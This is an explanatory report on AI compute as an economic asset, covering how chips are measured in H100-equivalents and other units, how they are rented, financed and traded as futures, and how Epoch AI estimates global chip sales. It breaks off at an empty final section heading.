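# AI compute as an economic asset: how it is counted, priced, financed and controlled

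## What is AI compute, and why is it treated as an asset?

AI compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. People use the term loosely to mean the arithmetic a system performs, the speed at which a machine performs it, or the specialised chips and data centres that do the work. Companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand, rent time on them to one another and borrow money against them. An asset is something a firm pays for now because it expects income or use from it later, and AI chips meet that description. They are unusual assets because a single chip can cost as much as a new car, yet newer chips outperform it within a few years and nobody can save its unused processing time for later.

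### FLOP, number formats, training and inference

Running an AI model means multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a computing job is the number of FLOP it requires, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s.

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10^26 FLOP and a chatbot's reply at around 10^14. At full speed, a chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s would finish the reply in a tenth of a second and the training run in about 3,200 years. A hundred thousand such chips working together would finish the training run in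 about 12 days, or longer in practice, because real jobs reach only part of a chip's peak speed (that share is its utilisation). Developers therefore want very large numbers of chips that can work on one job. Inference also needs large numbers of chips because, although each reply is small, there are a great many of them.

Speed also depends on how precisely the chip handles each number. Computers store numbers as binary digits, or bits, and a 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do each second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). AI developers have learned to use less precise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little room left to go lower. One chip therefore has several official speeds, and a comparison between two chips means little unless both speeds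 are for the same format.

### From chip to campus

Only a few companies design AI chips. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, a very fast memory that is the chip's most expensive component. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. TSMC and the memory makers rely on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these firms can expand, and Epoch AI judged memory to be perhaps the tightest constraint at the end of 2025. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, makes its Ascend chips through a separate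 supply chain.

A server holds several AI chips alongside ordinary processors and storage. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a fridge. Network cables and switches connect the racks into a cluster, so that many chips on one site can work on the same job. A data centre houses the racks and supplies them with power and cooling, and several data centres on one plot make a campus. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The campus costs $32 billion, covers an area larger than 450 soccer fields, and needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

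Electricity figures for such sites are easy to misread because power can be measured in three ways. The narrowest measure counts only the chips, at around 1,000 watts each. IT power is what all the computing equipment can draw, including the other processors and the network. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the power draw of a whole site at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Together, these ratios imply that a site with 100 megawatts of chips has roughly 130 to 170 megawatts of IT power and 200 megawatts of facility power. These figures are all capacities, and actual consumption typically averages 60–80% of capacity because equipment sits idle or undergoes maintenance.

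### From chip designer to end user

*AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, an October 2026 article in Hindustan Times, outlines the simplest version of the commercial chain. A designer such as Nvidia sells chips to an equipment maker such as Dell, which builds them into servers and sells those to a data-centre operator. The operator then rents out access for a fixed period, often several years. Operators include the hyperscalers (a handful of giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and neoclouds (specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips). Their customers include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers use the rented chips to build and run models, and sell access to people and businesses. Users' fees help to pay the developer's rent, and investors make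 up the difference until the fees cover it. The rent repays whoever financed the chips.

Most of the large firms have more than one role in this chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, uses part of its computing capacity for its own AI laboratory and rents another part to outside customers, including Anthropic. Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI, and also rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Meta owns many chips but still rents more from Google and CoreWeave.

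Owner and user are therefore often different companies, so a count of who "has" the compute depends on whether it counts owners or users. Epoch AI assigns chips to the cloud company even when a developer uses all of them, and by that rule OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they run on. Another Epoch AI dataset lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Legal ownership can be even more complicated. A technology company may share a site with outside investors through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for one deal to borrow money, own the asset and lease it out. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally and advises against using its figures for financial analysis.

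### Why compute behaves like a capital good

A capital good, such as a lorry, a loom or an office block, is something a firm buys in order to produce something else. Chips and data centres are capital goods. Their purchase price is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent upfront on things that last. Electricity, staff and repairs are running costs, which continue for as long as the equipment is in use. Most of the cost of AI compute is capex, since energy costs little compared with the hardware, as Ostrovsky notes. An owner who has already paid for the chips does better to rent them out cheaply than to switch them off, provided the rent covers the running costs, so rents can fall a long way before supply shrinks.

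Installed chips are a stock, counted at a given date, and the service they provide is a flow, counted over a period. The usual unit for the flow is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies a unit of 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month, for the exchange operator's planned contracts. The whole flow is harder to value. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)'s *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the stock installed at the end of 2025 yields a service worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is three times the bottom, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude.

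A data-centre operator is in effect a landlord that rents out chips. It should pay no more for a chip than the rent the chip will earn over its life, minus running costs, with later years discounted more heavily. The operator knows the purchase price when it buys, but it has to forecast the rent, the share of hours the chip will be rented and how long the chip will stay useful.

Those forecasts have to account for how quickly working chips lose value as newer ones do the same work for less. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar of hardware has roughly doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If rents followed only that trend, an hour on an existing chip would lose about 24% of its price each year. Actual rents have been more volatile. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic-language column of October 2026, reports that the hourly rent of Nvidia's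 H100, a chip from 2022, reached $8 during the shortage of early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025. When the column was published, it was $2.77, against $5.86 for the newer B200. The B200 rents for more because it is newer, but rents for older chips also rise and fall with scarcity.

AI chips remain useful for years after their release. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading chips starting with the V100 in 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. After that, a chip can still run models for users or train smaller ones.

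Because chips earn rent, their owners can borrow against them, as a landlord mortgages a building. The lender then depends on the same forecasts as the owner, and lenders have found those forecasts hard to make. Many smaller operators pay double-digit interest rates, according to Hindustan Times. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) describes growing doubt among banks and investors about how long expensive AI chips can serve as sound collateral. These problems have led to interest in futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date. An AI cloud could use them to lock in its income, and the publication Transformer points out that the agreed price would give lenders a way to value that income.

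### How compute differs from oil and land

Terry Duffy, who runs CME Group and hopes to host trading in compute, calls it "the new oil of the 21st century". *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports the line along with objections to it. The slogan conflates GPU-hours with the chips that supply them. A GPU-hour resembles oil because it is an input that a business uses up, while a chip is more like an oil rig or a rented building.

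The GPU-hour is an awkward commodity because it can't be stored. An oil producer who dislikes today's price can keep the oil and sell it later, but an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. The owner could store the chip itself, but it would still age. Because no stock of hours can be released in a shortage or built up in a glut, any mismatch between supply and demand directly affects the rental price. Electricity has a similar problem, and formvfunction's blog post *Could Compute Become a Commodity?* treats it as the closest analogue. From the mid-1990s, regional grid operators in the United States built markets where participants could trade power by time and place, even though nobody could store it at scale, so a lack of storage does not by itself rule out a working market.

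The more serious obstacle is that compute is not uniform. An hour on an H100 is not interchangeable with an hour on a B200, and CME Group drafted a separate contract for each. Rents also vary with the provider, the region and the length of the agreement, and buyers and sellers mostly negotiate them in private. Al Bayan describes a 1999 attempt to trade internet bandwidth, in which quality varied too much for traders to agree on a standard. That market collapsed along with Enron, the energy company behind it. A commodity market can use one trusted grade as its benchmark even if that grade is a small fraction of world output, as the crude oil market does with West Texas Intermediate. In compute, each new generation of chips could make the benchmark obsolete.

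Compute also differs from land, which keeps its location and isn't superseded by a better model every couple of years. Land has many owners, whereas Nvidia dominates the supply of chips, the hyperscalers hold most of the capacity and a few AI laboratories account for much of the demand. The CFTC worries that dominant firms could move prices. Its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be uniform or liquid enough to support a normal futures market, though it calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity". Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, told the regulator's advisory committee that price indexes from Silicon Data, a data firm in which DRW is an investor, are robust and hard to manipulate.

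CME Group had planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026 but lacked regulatory approval (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC extended its review to 9 November. Smaller exchanges outside the United States went ahead. By October, the trading firm Architect Financial Technologies was offering compute futures from its exchange in Bermuda (Hindustan Times). On 3 December, the price-index company Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on the rental prices of four Nvidia chips, on a Cypriot-supervised trading venue open only to professional members. Such a listing gives compute a public forward price only if enough people trade on it.

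### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Analysts state the size of a fleet of AI chips in H100-equivalents, gigawatts or dollars. H100-equivalents measure how much computing the fleet could do, by converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated peak speed. Gigawatts measure how much power a grid operator will need to supply, and they suit outside observers, who can estimate a site's power from satellite images and permits. The fleet's cost in dollars determines who can afford it and how much it must earn to cover that cost.

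The same chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, gigawatts or dollars. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes an Epoch AI count that puts the world stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents, or over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI (2025) gives a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power. However, its ownership data include only the rated power draw of the chips, so applying the $29 billion to those figures without first doubling them would give about half the real cost.

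The units also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, while the record IT power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times. Much of the gap comes from newer chips, which do more computing per watt. Epoch AI also finds that the power used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so spending on chips follows power more closely than computing capacity.

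## What does an H100-equivalent measure, and what does it miss?

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is an amount of rated computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

The formula uses 1,979 trillion operations a second as the H100's speed. "Dense" speeds exclude the higher figures that makers also advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, the formula uses the 16-bit speed, because the chip does 8-bit work no faster than 16-bit work.

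Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of H100s is easier to picture than a count of operations. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands major developers now use this format widely for training and inference.

### Converting a fleet

To count a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, an analyst converts each type of chip and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for 100,000 of each of four chips, using ratings from *AI Chip Sales* and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The GB200 is a version of Nvidia's B200 that comes in racks of 72 linked chips.

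| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | H100e for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 253,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 (1,299 ÷ 1,979) | 66,000 |
| Whole fleet | | | 649,000 |

Measured in H100-equivalents, 100,000 GB200s count as 253,000 and 300,000 Trainium2s count as 197,000, so the GB200s rank higher even though there are a third as many of them.

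Analysts who know only a site's power must estimate its computing capacity from that, and the result depends heavily on which chips they assume. Epoch AI estimates that each installed H100 accounts for 1,453 watts of IT power, each Trainium2 for 871 and each GB200 for 2,090. At those rates, one megawatt supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, 750 if they are Trainium2s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales over time. That gave about three chips of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) for every two of the newer Blackwell generation, which works out to roughly 945 H100e per megawatt.

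Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents is simple division, and most of the error comes from the counts themselves. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

### How the number format changes the ratio

A chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so most pairs of chips have the same speed ratio at 16 bits as at 8. The exceptions are chips that lack one of these formats. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode would count as one H100 in a 16-bit comparison and as half an H100 in Epoch AI's.

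Four-bit formats cause a larger discrepancy, because newer Nvidia chips have a 4-bit mode and the H100 doesn't. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second and the later B300 at 13,500 trillion. An H100 has to run a 4-bit model at its 8-bit speed, so for this work a B200 is worth about 4.5 H100s and a B300 about 6.8. At 8 bits, a B200 is worth about 2.3. An 8-bit count leaves out the B300's extra 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet counts the GB200 and the GB300, the rack version of the B300, as 2.53 H100-equivalents each.

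US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the format. At 8 bits, the H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit score is the same because it runs half as fast with twice as many bits. Where a chip's formats give different scores, the rules take the highest. The B200 scores 36,000, which is 2.3 times the H100's score and the same as the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. The B300 scores 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's score, because TPP counts its 4-bit speed, though it weights each 4-bit operation half as much as an 8-bit one. Like H100e, TPP doesn't measure memory.

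### The Standardized Compute Unit

Contracts for renting compute need a unit of use that includes time. In May 2026 CME Group and Silicon Data announced futures built around a Standardized Compute Unit (SCU). *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one SCU as one H100 doing 16-bit work for an hour, with preset coefficients to convert other chips. A thousand H100s running for a day would supply 24,000 SCUs. Using 16-bit work as the standard matters little for chips whose speed scales with precision in the usual way, but it leaves out the benefit of a fast 4-bit mode. CME Group's final contracts avoid the need for conversion by specifying hours on a named chip.

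The name is confusing because several organisations use it for different things. Li and colleagues found at least five. Symmetric Research's version is for valuing chips as loan collateral and accounts for energy use, the mix of work and the losses when many chips work together. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud multiplies speed by bandwidth. Another Chinese company, DataCanvas, bills customers in "degrees" of compute, each equal to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for an hour, so an H100-hour is about 3.2 degrees.

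Rents are a rough check on these conversions. At the October 2026 rents that Al Bayan reported, an hour on a B200 cost 2.1 times as much as an hour on an H100. That is close to the B200's 8-bit ratio of 2.3 and well below its 4-bit ratio of 4.5.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrives as fast as its arithmetic units can use it. Well-optimised jobs typically achieve 35–50% of peak, and poorly optimised ones as little as 10–20%. The proportion lost varies with the chip and the job, so H100e can rank fleets incorrectly.

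Memory is the biggest factor that an H100-equivalent misses. A model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips that run it. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 1,053 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits. Eight H200s can hold the whole model, but eight H100s hold only 640 GB, so an operator using H100s must compress the model or split it across more machines.

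Nvidia's H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with larger and faster memory. Both chips count as one H100e, but the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Its memory is only 1.4 times as fast (4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35). The larger memory, which lets a chip serve more users at once, probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

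Links between chips matter because large models run on many chips that constantly exchange results. Wing VC cites measurements in which the same B200 processor produced either 941 or 4,130 tokens a second, depending on how it was linked to others. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Software can also keep a chip from reaching its rated speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without further work. It also lists reliability as part of performance. In a large training job, thousands of chips wait for one another's results, so one faulty chip can delay the rest.

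Li and colleagues tried to measure how much chips' specifications differ from their performance in practice, using a unit that combines speed with memory, links and energy use. Their calibrated ratings differed from specification-sheet ratings by about 10% for the H200, 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. These percentages are weak evidence about any particular chip, because Li and colleagues are promoting the unit and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated ratings from the specification sheets.

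### Why memory often limits text generation

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from its memory the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of study notes, works through the calculation for Llama 2 7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model occupies 14 GB. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes 4.2 milliseconds to read the model once. That limits a single user to about 240 tokens a second.

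The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 14 billion FLOP. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s (the notes mistakenly use the 8-bit figure), that takes 0.014 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make almost no difference to the user. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output.

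Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once to generate everyone's next token. On these figures, arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters at about 300 users. But memory fills up well before then, because the chip also stores intermediate results for all the text so far in each conversation, called the key-value (KV) cache. For Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, the model's maximum. An 80 GB H100 has room for the model and about 30 such conversations. Generating the next token for all of them takes about 23 milliseconds of reading and only half a millisecond of arithmetic.

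Newer models have more compact caches but handle much longer texts. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving parts of the cache to ordinary memory or even solid-state drives when long conversations exceed what the chip can hold.

When a chip processes a prompt, its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters. SemiAnalysis therefore considers high-bandwidth memory very valuable for generating text but not for processing prompts.

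Workloads differ greatly in the mix of resources they use, even on identical hardware. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on a server with eight B200s, varying the length of the text and the number of requests handled together. Consumption of a single resource, such as memory bandwidth, differed by a factor of up to 45 between workloads. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, also differ substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory. A fixed exchange rate between two chips therefore can't be right for all of these workloads.

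### The Inference Performance Index

Jason Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) on 9 November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at the same time, using one demanding job as the standard. In that job, the chip already has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The estimate accounts for memory size and bandwidth, links between chips, and low-precision arithmetic, as well as peak speed.

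The index rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, while in H100e it equals only about 2.5. Neither memory capacity nor bandwidth alone explains the difference, since the GB300 has about twice the H200's memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth. The advantage must come from a combination of improvements, including 4-bit arithmetic and links within the rack. One million H200s and 395,000 GB300s each count as one million H100e, but by the index the GB300s could serve 3.2 times as many agent requests.

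*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, 18 November 2026) applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. Most of this gain came from Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak computing speed, or about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100e as other chips.

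The 90% range for the 4.6 figure, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped but not errors in the index. Those errors could be large, because the index doesn't account for immature software or the design of particular models. In a check using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted. The growth figure still holds if the index overestimates all chips equally, but real capacity grew more slowly if it overestimates new chips more than old ones. The result is also specific to work with very long cached texts, and the gap between the chips could be smaller for short chats.

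Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement, with Nvidia's VR200 rated at about 2.2 times the GB300.

### Measured benchmarks

The IPI is still calculated from specifications, but benchmarks that run real models on real chips can test it. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes InferenceX, one of the broadest of these benchmarks. It runs open-weight models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, and repeats a test when the software or another part of the configuration changes. It records tokens per second per user and per chip, the delay before the first token, energy per token and cost per million tokens. The code and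 results are public. Nvidia maintains the open-source software behind InferenceX's agent test, although anyone can inspect or rerun it.

Some InferenceX tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. InferenceX's agent test, AgentX, instead replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses, the reuse of earlier text and the smaller agents working in parallel. The prompts are synthetic, but they preserve the lengths and timing that determine the load on the chip and its memory.

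A system's measured speed depends on how heavily the operator loads it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that the industry body MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user received only 32 a second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, total output fell to 804 tokens a second, while each user received 161 and nine in ten waited less than a fifth of a second for the first token. Total output differed by a factor of about 60, so a measured speed means little without the load at which it was measured.

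Chip makers can choose the comparison that suits them. Citing InferenceX, NVIDIA claims up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt for the GB300 than for the Hopper generation. On AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis, it reports up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt as on the H200. The table compares these claims with the two calculated measures. The per-megawatt figures for peak speed and the IPI use Epoch AI's estimates of server power, 1,944 watts per GB300 and 1,275 per H200.

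| Measure | GB300's advantage per chip | GB300's advantage per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, against H200 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Inference Performance Index, against H200 | 8 times | 5.2 times |
| AA-AgentPerf, against H200 (NVIDIA) | not given | up to 20 times |
| InferenceX, against Hopper (NVIDIA) | not given | up to 50 times |

Nvidia's "up to" figures are best cases. AA-AgentPerf counts only the agents that a system can serve at a required speed. If that speed is close to the H200's maximum, the H200 can serve very few agents and the GB300's advantage becomes enormous. A lower required speed would produce a smaller ratio. Even so, both the measurements and the index show that peak speed greatly understates the GB300's advantage for agents.

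### When to use H100-equivalents

The count works well for adding up the raw arithmetic capacity of different chips and tracking the total over time. It also gives a reasonable first estimate of how long a large training run would take, because training processes a lot of text at once and so keeps the arithmetic units busier than text generation does. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or 29 days using 16-bit. This estimate assumes that the chips are on one well-connected site and have software suited to the job.

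H100e is a poor guide to how many users a fleet can serve. It understates what newer fleets can do for AI agents, and its 2.6-fold growth figure leaves out much of the past year's increase in agentic inference capacity. The IPI is a better starting point for estimating how many users a fleet can serve, and a benchmark measured on the right model at a realistic load is better still. The InferenceX benchmark doesn't include Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, so comparisons involving those chips still rely heavily on published specifications.

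The same problem affects anyone valuing chips as an investment. An H100 and an H200 have identical H100e ratings, but a buyer who expects to earn money from each token should be willing to pay more for the H200.

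## How much AI compute exists, and how fast is it growing?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Projecting from published growth rates gives a total of about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Most designers don't publish shipment figures, so analysts infer them. Nvidia's financial reports are the natural starting point because its chips provide most of the world's AI compute and it discloses more about its sales than its rivals do.

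### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue from them by the price of a chip. Each quarter Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue, split into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (mainly cables and switches). Epoch AI uses the compute revenue and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

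| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The next step is to split each quarter's compute revenue between chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they discuss results. For example, they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025 and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter.

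Epoch AI then sets a price range for each chip model from press reports and analysts' estimates. It uses $22,000–30,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2025, $33,000–42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000–49,000 for a GB300. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip.

For example, dividing the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by about $37,000 per chip gives roughly 295,000 chips. About 70% of Nvidia's quarter fell in 2024, which leaves a little over 200,000 chips for the last three months of that year. Epoch AI's quarterly table of January 2026 lists 201,000 for the same period.

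In an earlier, much simpler version of the method, Epoch AI assumed that every chip Nvidia sold in 2022 was an A100 and every later one an H100, and estimated a total of roughly 3 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to mid-2024. The Nvidia entries in the January 2026 table add up to about 2.6 million for the same period, so the extra detail lowered the estimate by about 13%.

### Checking the estimate against Nvidia's totals

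In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a separate GPU. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The model's combined chip count is within 3% of Nvidia's, but it includes too few Blackwells, the more powerful chips. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 2.54 million Blackwells would contain only about 5 million pieces of silicon. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell prices too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than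 the model assumes.

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it appears, because Epoch AI used Huang's disclosure when it set its Hopper prices. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI had attributed about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price, so it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025. It made no such correction for Blackwell, so the 15% shortfall there is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a coding error that set Nvidia's prices for 2024–2025 higher than intended and made the chip counts too low.

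### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that does the detailed design work and arranges manufacturing. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Around 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of the custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google.

TPUs have had no open market price, so Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. It assumes a gross margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. This gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPUv7, with a range of $9,800–14,700. Epoch AI also estimates how many TPUs of each generation Broadcom made, relying heavily on conversations with experts.

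These extra steps make the TPU ranges wider than Nvidia's. For the third quarter of 2024, the 90% range for the TPU v5e runs from 216,000 to 535,000 chips, a factor of 2.5. The range for the H100 and H200 in the same quarter runs from 676,000 to 930,000, a factor of 1.4.

AMD sells its AI chips openly, but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. It disclosed more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate the chips' share of AMD's data-centre revenue, which it puts at 25–40% in the second quarter.

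Amazon rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so their number can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. Epoch AI initially estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, using satellite images of two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, company statements, and analysts' views of how much of the fleet those campuses held. In a note in its January table, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" that the number exceeded 2 million. On 5 February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 5% of Epoch AI's January world total.

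Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, but warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers too literally. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes unit sales in its annual report. Epoch AI infers from these that the company sold about 110,000 units of its main AI chip in 2025, each equivalent to about a quarter of an H100.

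### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave the first total from this database, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. The same article implies totals of about 12 million at the end of June 2025 and about 16 million at the end of September.

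Epoch AI updated the chip sales data in *AI chips* on 24 November 2026. Its *Data Insights* reports that 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold a year. As a rough estimate, that rate would turn the 12 million of mid-2025 into about 31 million by mid-2026. The third quarter would then add about 8 million, if quarterly sales have grown from 4 million at the end of 2025 at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

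| Date | Cumulative sales, H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 12 million | Epoch AI |
| September 2025 | about 16 million | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | about 20 million | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | about 31 million | projected from Epoch AI's growth rate |
| September 2026 | about 39 million | projected from Epoch AI's growth rates |

The 4 million for the end of 2025 is the difference between two rounded totals, so it is imprecise. If the true figure were 3 million, the projected third-quarter addition would be about 6 million and the September 2026 total roughly 37 million. If it were 5 million, the addition would be about 10 million and the total roughly 41 million.

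### Chips sold and chips running

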